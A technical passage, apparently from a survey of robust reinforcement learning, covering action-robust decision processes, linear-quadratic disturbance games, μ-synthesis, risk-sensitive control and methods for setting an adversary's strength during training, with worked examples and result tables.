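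Many methods do not allow that switch. In a comparison of robust training methods, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that methods which perturb physical parameters typically hold them fixed within each episode, unlike methods based on external forces. The parameter-based methods therefore keep the link between states that a force adversary breaks. However, they cover only the variations the designer lists, so an adversary limited to mass and friction never produces a belt or a delayed motor.

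There is little direct evidence on which adversary works best. Lutter and colleagues' algorithm combines several, so its success on a real pendulum and cartpole with added weights doesn't show which of them works best. *Taming the Adversary* compares adversaries more recently, but it argues from earlier work rather than from an experiment. An adversary that can perturb only the agent's actions has bounded influence by construction, but it suits errors in the actions better than persistent changes in the dynamics. Policies trained against the paper's own force adversary also coped with wrong masses, clearly on a double pendulum and less clearly on a single one.

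Perturbing the agent's observations is a different problem, because the transition kernel stays the same but the agent must act on false information about the state. The agent's best response may be to remember and compare past observations, which no kernel in 𝒫 can represent.

### Action-robust decision processes

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) gives the most detailed treatment of the action adversary. The designer specifies only a number α between 0 and 1, not an uncertainty set. The game has two versions.

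In the probabilistic version, the system executes the agent's action with probability 1 − α and the adversary's with probability α. If the adversary plays ν, the kernel is

P_ν(s, a, s′) = (1 − α)P(s, a, s′) + α Σ_b ν(s, b)P(s, b, s′).

The set of these kernels is convex and s-rectangular. The adversary's action also changes the reward, in the same proportions. Tessler and colleagues write the possible kernels and rewards as two sets, but one adversary action determines both, so the worst case must be taken over pairs of kernel and reward. Choosing the two separately could combine the reward of one bad action with the next state of another and give a lower value than the game's.

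To solve the game, let V(s) be its value from state s and define

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′)V(s′),

the return from executing a once and playing the game from then on. If the agent picks a and the adversary picks b, the expected return is (1 − α)q(s, a) + αq(s, b). Neither term contains both actions, so

max_a min_b [(1 − α)q(s, a) + αq(s, b)] = (1 − α) max_a q(s, a) + α min_b q(s, b).

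The agent's problem at each state is now an ordinary maximization, which a deterministic action always solves. The order of moves doesn't matter, so the adversary gains nothing by seeing the agent's action.

The adversary still affects the agent's choice, through V. Suppose a robot at a fork can cross a ledge for a reward of 10 or walk around it for 8. One wrong step on the ledge leaves it with nothing, and it crosses safely with probability 1 − α. It should therefore take the ledge if α is below 0.2 and walk around if α is above that.

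Tessler and colleagues also prove that a simple alternating scheme converges. Each round finds the agent's best policy against the current adversary, computes the adversary's best one-step change, and moves the adversary a fraction η of the way there. This multiplies the distance to the game's value by at most 1 − η + γη per round. At γ = 0.9, that factor is 0.9 for η = 1 and 0.99 for η = 0.1. The proof assumes exact computation. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later gave a learning algorithm for this version. Its regret, the return lost while learning, is of the smallest order any algorithm can guarantee.

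In the noisy version, the system always executes a blend, (1 − α)a + αb. The resulting kernels,

P_ν(s, a, s′) = Σ_b ν(s, b)P(s, (1 − α)a + αb, s′),

again form a convex set at each state, but the two actions no longer separate. Tessler and colleagues show this with a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. At α = 0.1, a deterministic agent does best with a = 1 or a = −1, and the adversary pulls the other way, which leaves 0.8² = 0.64. An agent that tosses a coin between 1 and −1 earns 0.81 + 0.01b² on average, so it guarantees 0.81.

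The coin helps because this reward is convex in the executed action, with its highest values at the two ends. If q(s, ·) is concave in the executed action instead, replacing a random action with its mean never lowers the agent's guarantee, so a deterministic policy suffices. A deterministic policy also suffices in Lutter and colleagues' continuous-time setting. The two players' terms separate again there because the action enters the dynamics linearly and the action penalty depends only on the agent's own command.

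### What the two versions cover

Tessler and colleagues suggest that the probabilistic version corresponds to sudden pushes and the noisy version to a heavier or lighter robot. We can check the noisy version on the cart. With α = 0.1, the executed force at full braking lies between 0.8 and 1 N, which produces the same accelerations as full force on carts of 1 to 1.25 kg. Covering masses up to 2 kg requires α = 0.25. No α can reproduce a lighter cart at full force, because blending two permitted commands never exceeds the motor's maximum.

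No kernel in the probabilistic version matches that of a cart with the wrong mass, although the adversary can match the heavy cart's average acceleration. Each kernel gives the nominal next state a probability of at least 1 − α, whereas a cart with a different mass always reaches a different speed when the motor is on.

Tessler and colleagues nevertheless tested both versions on changed masses. They built each version into DDPG, an algorithm that trains a deterministic policy network, and added a second network for the adversary. On the Hopper task they tried five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, several ratios of agent updates to adversary updates, and three exploration schemes. They trained each combination with five random seeds and tested the final policies over 100 episodes, without an adversary, on masses not used in training. The probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15.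 The noisy version often did well too, but small changes in its settings could change its performance drastically.

They then tested both versions on other MuJoCo tasks with α fixed at 0.1 and no retuning. Both beat plain DDPG on most of these tasks, even without perturbation. They had chosen the Hopper settings using the same kind of test, so these results are better evidence than the ones on Hopper. On InvertedPendulum the probabilistic version did worse than DDPG, perhaps because an adversary at α = 0.1 is too strong for balancing a pole.

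The probabilistic set excludes every changed mass, so coverage cannot explain the probabilistic version's gains when the mass changes. Tessler and colleagues suggest that action robustness acts as regularization, a constraint in training that helps a policy generalize. One of their tests supports this for the noisy version, which kept most of its improvement when the adversary influenced only the updates and the agent alone collected the data. The probabilistic version needed the adversary in both the updates and the data collection. Giving the adversary more updates than the agent made results worse, although in theory the order of optimization should not matter for the probabilistic version. The agent also got fewer updates in that test, so the cause of the worse results is unclear.

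They are open about the main limitation: a single number α is convenient, but the method cannot handle every kind of worst-case perturbation.

### Computing the adversary instead of training it

A more recent method does without the second network. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let the adversary add a perturbation δ to the agent's action, with no component larger than ε. They evaluate a policy π by repeatedly applying the update

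Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ E_s′ [ min over δ of E_a′ Q(s′, a′ + δ) ],

where a′ is the action π draws at the next state. The minimum sits outside the expectation over a′, so the adversary knows the policy but not the action it has drawn. Nie and colleagues prove that the update converges to the policy's return against its optimal adversary. They also prove that alternating it with a step that improves the policy against the worst δ converges to the optimal policy.

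With neural networks, gradient descent searches for the worst δ, so the minimum is only approximate. The practical versions also maximize a weighted sum of the ordinary and worst-case values, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary value. Even a perfect optimizer would therefore return a compromise between the two rather than the robust optimum.

The table gives returns for the version built on TD3, a successor to DDPG. Each cell shows the return without an attack, then the return under the strongest attack tested. For Tessler and colleagues' method, Nie and colleagues report the better of its two versions in each case.

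| Task | TD3 | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

Without an attack, the new method has the highest return on every task. Under the strongest attack, it beats the better of the other two methods by more than the reported error ranges only on Ant, and on the other tasks it still loses about three quarters of its return. A version built on PPO, another standard algorithm, holds up better. On Hopper, its return under the strongest attack is 2575, compared with 1852 for the best alternative.

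The low scores for the older method conflict with Tessler and colleagues' finding that action-robust training usually helps even without perturbations. But their baseline was DDPG, and tuning may explain some of the difference.

The strongest attack used a value function trained for each finished policy with the update above. It reduced TD3's score on Walker2d to 740, whereas an attack based on the ordinary value function, which assumes no further perturbations, reduced it only to 1938. Testing with only the weaker attack would have overstated TD3's worst-case score by more than a factor of two.

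Computing the adversary makes it a better opponent but does not add new kinds of error to the game. Nie and colleagues trained with ε between 0.1 and 0.3. On the cart, a limit of 0.3 N covers masses up to 1.43 kg at full braking, but the set still does not include the belt.

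## The linear-quadratic game, where the equivalence can be computed

In one class of disturbance games, a designer can calculate the equilibrium, the model errors it protects against and the true worst case, and then compare them. In a linear-quadratic game the next state is a linear function of the state x, the control u and the disturbance w, and the cost is quadratic:

x′ = Ax + Bu + Dw, cost = Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu − g²wᵀw).

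Control theorists use costs instead of rewards, so the agent, here called the controller, minimizes this sum and the adversary maximizes it. The sum runs over all time steps without discounting. The matrix Q weights the state's distance from zero, and R weights the use of the motors. The adversary's force has no limit but incurs the penalty g²wᵀw from Morimoto and Doya's game, where g is the attenuation level.

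### The Riccati equation

Suppose the value of the game from state x is xᵀPx for some matrix P. Then P must satisfy

xᵀPx = min_u max_w [xᵀQx + uᵀRu − g²wᵀw + x′ᵀPx′].

Setting the derivatives with respect to u and w to zero gives u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx′ and w = g⁻²DᵀPx′. Substituting both into the dynamics gives x′ = Λ⁻¹Ax, where

Λ = I + (BR⁻¹Bᵀ − g⁻²DDᵀ)P.

The value equation then becomes the game's Riccati equation, and both players' strategies are linear in the state:

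P = Q + AᵀPΛ⁻¹A,
u = −Kx with K = R⁻¹BᵀPΛ⁻¹A,
w = Lx with L = g⁻²DᵀPΛ⁻¹A.

The solution P must also make g²I − DᵀPD positive definite, because the bracket above contains the term −wᵀ(g²I − DᵀPD)w and the adversary's best push is finite only under this condition. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the same condition for games with a finite horizon. When it holds, the game has a unique saddle point in feedback strategies. If the matrix has a negative eigenvalue at any step, the adversary can raise the cost without limit.

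The smallest useful example has a single number as its state and unit costs:

x′ = x + u + w, cost = Σ (x² + u² − g²w²).

The Riccati equation becomes p = 1 + p/(1 + (1 − 1/g²)p), which simplifies to

p² − p = g²/(g² − 1).

The controller plays u = −kx, where the feedback gain is k = p − 1, and the adversary plays w = (k/g²)x. Without an adversary (infinite g), p is 1.618 and k is 0.618. At g = 2, p is 1.758 and k is 0.758. The value is finite if g² > p. The two sides are equal at g = √2, where p = 2 and k = 1, so √2 is the lower limit on g.

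The table gives each controller's cost from x = 1 with no disturbance. The last column gives the controller's disturbance gain, which is the largest ratio of the size of the output (x, u) to the size of the disturbance w. The size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values over time.

| Attenuation level g | Feedback gain k | Undisturbed cost | Disturbance gain |
|---|---|---|---|
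| no adversary | 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.902 |
| 2 | 0.758 | 1.673 | 1.655 |
| 1.5 | 0.932 | 1.877 | 1.467 |
| √2 | 1 | 2 | 1.414 |

Preparing for the adversary raises the undisturbed cost by about 3% at g = 2 and by 24% at g = √2. The square of the last column is also the highest cost that disturbances with a total energy Σw² of 1 can cause when the system starts at rest (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*). That cost falls from 3.62 without an adversary to 2 at g = √2.

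Between g = 1 and g = √2 the Riccati equation still has a positive solution p, but p exceeds g² and is no longer the value of the game. At g = 1.2, for example, p is 2.38 and g² is 1.44. Here p is the value of a different game, in which the controller sees each push before acting. If the controller must act without seeing the push, the value is infinite, and so is the duality gap. A program that solves the equation without checking that p < g² would return a feedback gain of 1.38 at g = 1.2 and give no warning.

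The threshold also depends on the horizon. If the game ends with a final cost of x², the value at g = 1.3 is finite for a one-step game and infinite for a two-step game.

### Robustly stabilising controllers

Under u = −kx the undisturbed system follows x′ = (1 − k)x, so every k between 0 and 2 stabilises it. Many of these controllers still allow the adversary an unbounded payoff. For example, with k = 0.5 and g = 2, a constant disturbance w moves the state towards 2w, where u = −w. The control cost per step is then 4w² + w² = 5w², and the penalty on the disturbance is 4w². The adversary therefore gains w² at every step, and its total payoff grows without limit.

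A controller is robustly stabilising at level g if it stabilises the system and its disturbance gain is below g. For feedback gains up to 1, the most harmful disturbance is the constant push, and the condition is

√(1 + k²)/k < g.

Above 1 the controller overshoots, and the most harmful disturbance changes sign at every step. The condition is then

√(1 + k²)/(2 − k) < g.

At g = 2, the first inequality requires k > 1/√3, about 0.577, and the second requires k < 1.214, so only gains between these two values are robustly stabilising. As g falls, the interval shrinks around k = 1 and disappears at g = √2.

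The ordinary optimum, k = 0.618, lies inside the interval at g = 2, so it already stabilises the system robustly at that level. The adversary's best payoff from x = 1 is 1.92 against the ordinary optimum and 1.76 against the game's controller. At any g below 1.90, the payoff against the ordinary optimum is infinite.

For matrices, the test uses a second Riccati equation with K held fixed:

P = Q + KᵀRK + (A − BK)ᵀ[P + PD(g²I − DᵀPD)⁻¹DᵀP](A − BK).

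Zhang and colleagues show that the adversary's best reply to K is well defined if this equation has a positive semidefinite solution P for which g²I − DᵀPD is positive definite. The inner problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, but here it reduces to solving an equation.

### From disturbances to model errors

So far w has been an outside push, with the model assumed correct. The small-gain theorem behind Morimoto and Doya's method connects w to model error. Let z be the output whose squares make up the cost, (x, u) in the scalar example, and let the model error Δ be a stable system that takes in z and feeds back w. A controller that is robustly stabilising at level g then keeps the loop stable for every Δ with a gain of at most 1/g. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) uses the theorem in this form to cover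 the mismatch between a simulator and the real system.

The game gives a short proof for errors with a gain δ strictly below 1/g. Let V be the adversary's best payoff against the controller from the starting state. Whatever the disturbance,

Σ|z|² − g² Σ|w|² ≤ V.

If w comes from the model error, then Σ|w|² ≤ δ² Σ|z|². Combining the two inequalities gives

Σ|z|² ≤ V/(1 − g²δ²).

The cost is finite, so the state must return to zero. The proof uses only the size of w relative to z, so it holds whether w comes from the wind or from a wrong coefficient. It also covers errors with a gain of exactly 1/g, because a robustly stabilising controller's disturbance gain is strictly below g. Hu and colleagues point out that the guarantee extends to errors that vary over time, have their own memory or are nonlinear.

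In the scalar example, a model error can change both coefficients:

x′ = (1 + δ₁)x + (1 + δ₂)u.

Here w = δ₁x + δ₂u, and the gain of the error is √(δ₁² + δ₂²). A controller that is robustly stabilising at g = 2 therefore stabilises the system for every pair with δ₁² + δ₂² ≤ ¼. If only the coefficient of x is unknown, so that x′ = ax + u, this covers every a from 0.5 to 1.5. At a = 1.25, the cost bound for the controller with k = 0.758 is 2.34, and the true cost is 2.08.

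The controller can handle these errors even if the adversary doesn't produce them in equilibrium. At g = 2 the adversary plays w = 0.19x, which turns the nominal system into one with a = 1.19. The controller also handles a = 1.5, because the inequality holds for every disturbance, not just the equilibrium one. Looking only at the dynamics the adversary produced in training would therefore lead a designer to underestimate the range the controller can handle.

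### Where the guarantee is loose

The controller with k = 0.758 stabilises x′ = ax + u for every a between −0.24 and 1.76. The theorem covers only 0.40 to 1.60, even when applied with this controller's own disturbance gain of 1.655 instead of g = 2. Its range is narrower partly because it limits the size of an error regardless of sign, although a smaller a makes this system easier to stabilise. It also allows the error to depend on u, which an error in a cannot do.

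The theorem's guarantee is tight here for errors that can depend on both x and u. If the coefficient of x rises to 1.48 and that of u falls to 0.63, the state stays constant under the controller. This error has a gain of 0.604, which is 1/1.655. The guarantee is loose only when the designer knows something about the error that the theorem doesn't use.

Stability is also a weaker goal than the robust optimum. Suppose a can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The worst-case cost of each controller from x = 1 is then:

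| Controller | Feedback gain k | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 0.618 | 6.22 |
| game at g = 2 | 0.758 | 3.50 |
| best stationary controller | 1 | 2.67 |

Playing the game at g = 2 removes most of the excess cost but does not give the robust optimum, even though 1/g equals the largest error. The controller in the game minimizes the cost minus the adversary's penalty, and the robust problem has no such penalty.

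A different price closes the gap. An error in a depends on x alone, so |w| is at most |x|/2 and x² − 4w² is never negative. Adding any positive multiple c of this quantity to the cost can only raise it. The value of the game with cost

Σ [x² + u² + c(x² − 4w²)]

is therefore an upper bound on the best worst-case cost. At c = 1 the value is 2.91, with k = 0.915. At c = 0.7 it is 2.68, with k = 0.985. As c falls to ⅔, the value falls to 2.67 and k rises to 1, which is the robust optimum. Below ⅔ the adversary's payoff is infinite. With the right weight, then, the disturbance game and the robust problem have the same solution among stationary controllers. The result also holds if a changes at every step, because the worst a does not depend on the state.

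### Structured errors and μ-synthesis

The same idea works for several errors at once. Suppose one error takes in a signal v₁ and produces w₁, another takes in v₂ and produces w₂, and the rest of the system gives v₁ = 4w₂ and v₂ = 0.01w₁. An unstructured error with a gain of only ¼ can break the loop by feeding v₁ straight into w₂. With two separate errors, a signal has to pass through both channels, which multiplies it by 0.04δ₁δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the errors' gains. The loop is therefore safe as long as both gains are below 5. Applied without this structure, the small-gain theorem underestimates the tolerated error by a factor of 20. Weighting the two channels recovers the correct answer. Here the game should penalize w₂ 400 times as heavily as w₁ and weight v₂ 400 times as heavily as v₁.

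μ-synthesis is the design method built on this idea, named after the structured singular value μ, which measures how much structured error a system can tolerate. A controller achieves robust performance at level g if, for every error with the given structure and a gain of at most 1/g, the loop stays stable and its gain from outside disturbances to the performance output is at most g. The aim is to find the controller with the smallest such g. Checking this exactly is hard in general, so designers minimize an upper bound over the controller and the weights together.

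Keivan, Havens and colleagues (2021) note in *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that, with constant weights, the bound is exact for errors that vary over time. Otherwise it may be too cautious. So a game with constant weights can be exact for an actuator whose strength changes at every step, yet overstate the danger from one whose strength is wrong but fixed.

Their test system has two masses joined by a spring, with one motor on each mass. Each motor's force may be wrong by up to 25%. The adversary controls an input w that imitates the motor errors and an outside disturbance d, and the game's cost is

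Σ [xᵀQx + uᵀ(R + C)u − g²(wᵀCw + dᵀd)],

where C is a diagonal matrix of weights, one per motor. A higher weight makes the adversary pay more to imitate that motor's error, but also makes the motor more expensive for the controller to use. The weight appears in both places because the motor error is proportional to the command, so a controller that uses the motor less gives the error less to work with.

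Standard μ-synthesis alternates between improving the controller and improving the weights, a procedure called DK-iteration. Keivan and colleagues replaced both steps with versions that need only a simulator:

1. With the weights fixed, estimate the current controller's disturbance gain from simulated trajectories and set g slightly above it.
2. Solve the game at that g by adversarial reinforcement learning, training the adversary fully before each update of the controller.
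3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the gain stops falling.
4. Improve the weights by trying slightly larger and smaller values, then return to step 1.

After five rounds, the bound was within 2% of the value from model-based DK-iteration. A convex method that optimizes the controller and weights jointly gives almost the same value on this system, so the learned controller was close to the true optimum of the bound. Learning took about 2,500 controller updates and 25 minutes on a laptop, far longer than the model-based methods need. The procedure has no proof of convergence.

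The gain estimate in step 1 is usually too low, and if g is set below the controller's true gain, the adversary's payoff in step 2 is infinite. Keivan and colleagues therefore added a margin of 0.1 to the first estimate and 0.005 to later ones, and tuned such margins case by case.

Alternating between controller and weights can also stop in the wrong place, even with exact calculations. Keivan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free μ-Synthesis*, illustrate this with an example from the control theorist John Doyle, in which the designer chooses a controller parameter q and a scaling d to minimize the largest singular value of the matrix

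[−1, d; q/d, 1].

For a fixed q the best scaling is d = √q, and for a fixed d the best parameter is q = d², so optimizing one at a time makes no further progress once q = d². Starting from q = 72, the iteration sets d = 8.49 and stops at a bound of 8.54, although the bound approaches 1 as q and d go to zero together. A method that perturbs q and d at the same time reached the optimum.

They also tried two such joint searches on larger random systems, where the controller sees only part of the state and the earlier adversarial method does not directly apply. The table compares the resulting bounds with those from MATLAB's DK-iteration; smaller values are better.

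| Number of states | First joint search | Second joint search | DK-iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.17 | 17.16 | 20.54 |
| 20 | 17.39 | 16.26 | 18.68 |
| 30 | 38.42 | 37.05 | 32.50 |

The joint searches did better on the two smaller systems and worse on the largest. They are guaranteed to converge only to a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement, so none of these figures is known to be the best possible.

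### The same controller from random noise

The game's controller also solves a problem that has no adversary. Let w be Gaussian noise with variance 1, and minimize the long-run limit of

(2g²/T) log E exp[Σ(x² + u²)/(2g²)],

where the sum runs over T steps. This is risk-sensitive control. The exponential gives extra weight to expensive runs. For large g, the objective is roughly the average cost plus 1/(4g²) times the variance of the total cost per step. Zhang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both recall the classical result that the best controller is the one from the game at the same g.

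The penalty g²w² explains the match. Suppose an opponent replaces the noise distribution to maximize the average cost minus 2g² times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution is from the original. The maximum equals the exponential objective. Shifting the mean of the noise by w gives a divergence of w²/2, so the penalty for the shift is exactly g²w². The opponent can raise the cost further by changing the variance, but in this problem that doesn't change the best controller.

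In the scalar example with noise, the ordinary controller has an average cost of 1.62 per step and the controller for g = 2 has 1.67. The order reverses on the risk-sensitive objective at g = 2, where the ordinary controller has 2.62 and the controller for g = 2 has 2.32. Below g = √2, the risk-sensitive objective is infinite for every controller, as in the game.

In principle, a designer could therefore obtain the robust controller by sampling noisy runs, without training an adversary. Zhang and colleagues say they solve the game instead because the logarithm makes it hard to control the bias in gradients estimated from a fixed number of runs, and because an ordinary gradient step can take the controller out of the robustly stabilising set.

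## Setting the strength of the disturbance

Every disturbance adversary has a number that limits it, such as a force bound in newtons, a replacement probability, the radius of a set of kernels around the nominal model, or the attenuation level in linear-quadratic games. This number is part of the problem statement, so training the same robot at two strengths means solving two robust problems, which may have different optimal policies.

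Give the robot at the fork, with its ledge worth 10 and its walk worth 8, a third route that crosses three ledges in a row and pays 12. Each ledge is safe with probability 1 − α, where α is the replacement probability, so the worst-case returns are:

| Route | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| three ledges | 12 | 8.75 | 4.12 |
| one ledge | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| walk around | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The robust optimum is the three ledges when α is below 0.087, the single ledge when α is between 0.087 and 0.2, and the walk when α is above 0.2. The designer cannot determine from the training algorithm which range applies to the real robot.

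### Too weak and too strong

An adversary that is too weak leaves some plausible dynamics out of the game. The braking cart's 0.3 N adversary did not prepare it for a mass of 2 kg. If the adversary is too strong, the guarantee may still hold, but the policy becomes too cautious. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) show this in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, using a small grid with one rewarded goal and several cells that end the episode with a penalty. When the uncertainty set is large, the policy found by exact robust dynamic programming avoids the path to the goal.

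At still higher strengths, the agent cannot learn because every policy earns the same reward. This happens against a 1 N adversary, for instance, if the cart's reward depends only on stopping in time. Tasks with sparse rewards are especially prone to this problem. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) found that RARL did notably poorly on a cartpole task with sparse rewards, where the adversary could easily keep the agent from ever reaching a reward.

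The maximum force was set by hand for each task, from 0.0005 for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, to 1 for Hopper and 10 for a running quadruped. Acrobot's limit is so low because larger forces made its policy collapse completely. Choosing a force that the learner can withstand is a sensible way to get training to work, but that force may not be large enough to cover the errors in the simulator.

### Strength from data

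With recorded transitions from the real system, a designer can choose the radius so that the set contains the true kernel P* with a stated probability, say 1 − δ. Whenever it does,

min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ≤ R(π, P*) for every policy π.

The worst-case return is therefore a lower bound on the true return with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound holds for all policies at once, so it also holds for a policy chosen after looking at the data.

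Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the standard radius for a system with S states and A actions. If the data contain n transitions from state s under action a, the set at that pair consists of all next-state distributions p with

‖p − p̄‖₁ ≤ √((2/n) ln(S·A·2^S/δ)),

where p̄ holds the observed frequencies and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. For 10 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.51 after 100 observations of the pair and 0.05 after 10,000. Two distributions are never more than 2 apart, so with six observations or fewer the set contains every distribution. With 100 states, the pair needs about 600 observations to bring the radius down to 0.51. There are also more pairs to observe, so the total amount of data grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

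Prior knowledge can shrink the set. Petrik and Russell's Bayesian version draws many kernels from the posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the data. It then picks the smallest radius that leaves out less than a fraction δ/(SA) of the draws at each state-action pair.

Even this set is larger than necessary, because it gives a valid bound for every policy, and the designer will use only one. Let v be the robust value function of that policy. The bound holds if the set is safe for v, meaning that at each state, for the policy's action, some distribution in the set gives an expected v no higher than the true distribution does. A set can be safe for v without containing the true kernel, so coverage in the sense of 𝒫 ⊆ 𝒢 is sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary. Petrik and Russell's RSVF algorithm builds a set that is safe for one value function, solves the robust problem,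 adds the resulting value function to the list the set must be safe for, and repeats until the set is safe for the solution it produces.

All of this assumes that the data come from the kernel the policy will face, so transitions recorded on carpet give no protection on ice. The 1 − δ guarantee also applies to the exact minimum return over the set, which Petrik and Russell can compute because their sets are sa-rectangular. It does not apply to the lowest return that a trained adversary finds.

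A robot with continuous states never visits the same state twice, so there are no counts to put into the formula. A designer can instead measure the simulator's one-step prediction errors and use a high quantile of them as the radius. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a network to predict such a quantile from current conditions, so that the radius grows when forecasts are poor. But a radius that covers 95% of single steps will, on average, fail at 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates what it takes to cover a whole episode. With 1,000 steps, two safety constraints and a total failure probability of 2%, each constraint may fail at each step with a probability of at most 0.00001. The paper's 2,000 calibration points can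 resolve probabilities only down to about 0.0005, so the required margin becomes infinite. A finite margin would require about 100,000 points.

### Strength from tolerances and from held-out dynamics

Often there is no such data before deployment, but the disturbance limit can be set from a specification. For the braking cart, a load limit of 1 kg translates into a force limit of 0.5 N. This method depends on how good the list of tolerances is and how accurately they are converted into the adversary's units. It also tends to overstate the danger when there are many parameters, because an adversary that controls them independently will set them all to their worst limits at once.

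The remaining option is to train at several strengths and compare the policies on dynamics kept out of training. The usual method is to keep the strength with the best validation return. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which deals with one-step decisions, instead recomputes the decision at each candidate radius and checks how often the guaranteed bound holds on validation batches, with a target of at least 90%. The equivalent for a robot is to count the held-out kernels on which the policy achieves at least its guaranteed worst-case return. This tests the guarantee directly, whereas choosing by average return can select a policy whose guarantee is false.

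The designer needs enough held-out kernels, and they must resemble those the robot will meet. If the designer draws 29 kernels at random and the policy passes on all of them, the designer can say with 95% confidence that it would pass on at least 90% of such kernels, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. This is weaker than a worst-case guarantee, which covers every kernel in a set.

The 29-kernel test also requires the designer to fix the policy before drawing the kernels. Suppose ten strengths give ten policies, each of which fails on 10% of kernels. Each policy has a 4.7% chance of passing all 29 tests, so if the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 38%. Reporting only a policy that passes therefore raises the error rate from about 5% to 38%. The perturbations are also no longer new, because the designer used them to choose the policy. The designer can fix both problems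 by using a third group of kernels once, after the strength is final.

### Raising the adversary's skill during training

A strength that suits the finished policy can be too much for a beginner. Reddi and colleagues' method, QARL, leaves the force limit alone and starts with an adversary that uses its force badly. It adds entropy terms, which reward randomness, to both players' objectives:

max_μ min_ν J(μ, ν) + βH(μ) − τH(ν).

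J is the protagonist's return, μ and ν are the two players' policies, H is entropy, and β and τ are temperatures. The solution is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. In state s, the adversary picks push b with probability proportional to exp(−J(s, b)/τ), where J(s, b) is the protagonist's return after that push.

Suppose the adversary can choose between two pushes, one that leaves the protagonist a return of 100 and one that leaves it 60. The adversary picks the more harmful push 52.5% of the time at τ = 400, 73% at τ = 40 and 98% at τ = 10. This share approaches 100% as τ goes to zero, and if β also goes to zero, the game becomes the ordinary one again.

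QARL draws the temperature τ from a gamma distribution and moves this distribution in steps towards one concentrated near zero. Each step must keep the protagonist's expected return above a threshold set for the task (5 for Hopper, 10 for most others) and must not change the distribution too much. If the return falls below the threshold, the temperature stays where it is or rises. When Reddi and colleagues set the limit on the size of each step too low, the adversary was still partly random at the end of training, and when they set it too high, the adversary changed faster than the protagonist could adapt.

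In theory the curriculum starts at an infinite temperature, but in the experiments the mean temperature starts at 0.05 and ends near 0.001. At 0.05, under the formula, the adversary is already about seven times as likely to choose a push that lowers the protagonist's return by 0.1 as one that leaves it unchanged. The starting adversary was therefore far from fully random wherever the effects of pushes differed by more than a small fraction of the return.

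Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds each. They froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. In a separate test without an adversary, they varied properties such as mass and friction. All figures are changes relative to SAC, a standard algorithm, trained without an adversary.

| Method | Performance | Robustness to changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
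| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with noisy gradient updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| force limit raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| force limit raised by QARL's rule | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The paper's discussion treats the first column as nominal performance, although elsewhere the paper also uses "performance" for the return against the new adversary. Either way, QARL leads on both measures. The fourth row is the most informative comparison because its method applies the same automatic rule to the force limit instead of the temperature, and it ended up less robust than SAC. This may be because a weak adversary never pushes the protagonist hard, whereas a random one with the full force limit sometimes does, but the paper does not test this explanation.

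In another task, a quadruped had to cross a maze against a side wind. The policy trained with RARL failed, while the one trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg to the ground and withstood winds up to four times as strong as those in training. QARL therefore makes it easier to train against a disturbance of a given strength, but the designer still has to choose the force limit.

### Scaling the attack to the state

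Schott and colleagues object to using the same disturbance strength everywhere. A push that is harmless in an open field can make a narrow bridge impossible to cross. If the bridge is the only route, the agent learns nothing from being thrown off it every time.

Their reward-preserving attacks set a fraction ρ between 0 and 1. For each state and action, let Q_nom be the best achievable return without an attack and Q_worst the best achievable return against the strongest adversary in the set. An attack is admissible if a policy adapted to it can still earn

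Q_worst + ρ(Q_nom − Q_worst).

Suppose pushes can reach 10 N and ρ = 0.6. In the open field, the return falls steadily from 10 to 8 as the push grows from 0 to 10 N. The threshold is 9.2, so the adversary may push with up to 4 N. On the bridge, the return is 10 for pushes of up to 1 N and 0 for anything stronger. The threshold is 6, so the limit is 1 N. The bridge gets a lower limit because a push just over 1 N causes the full loss there. The size of the loss does not affect the limit. If the open-field return fell steadily from 10 to 0, the limit would still be 4 N.

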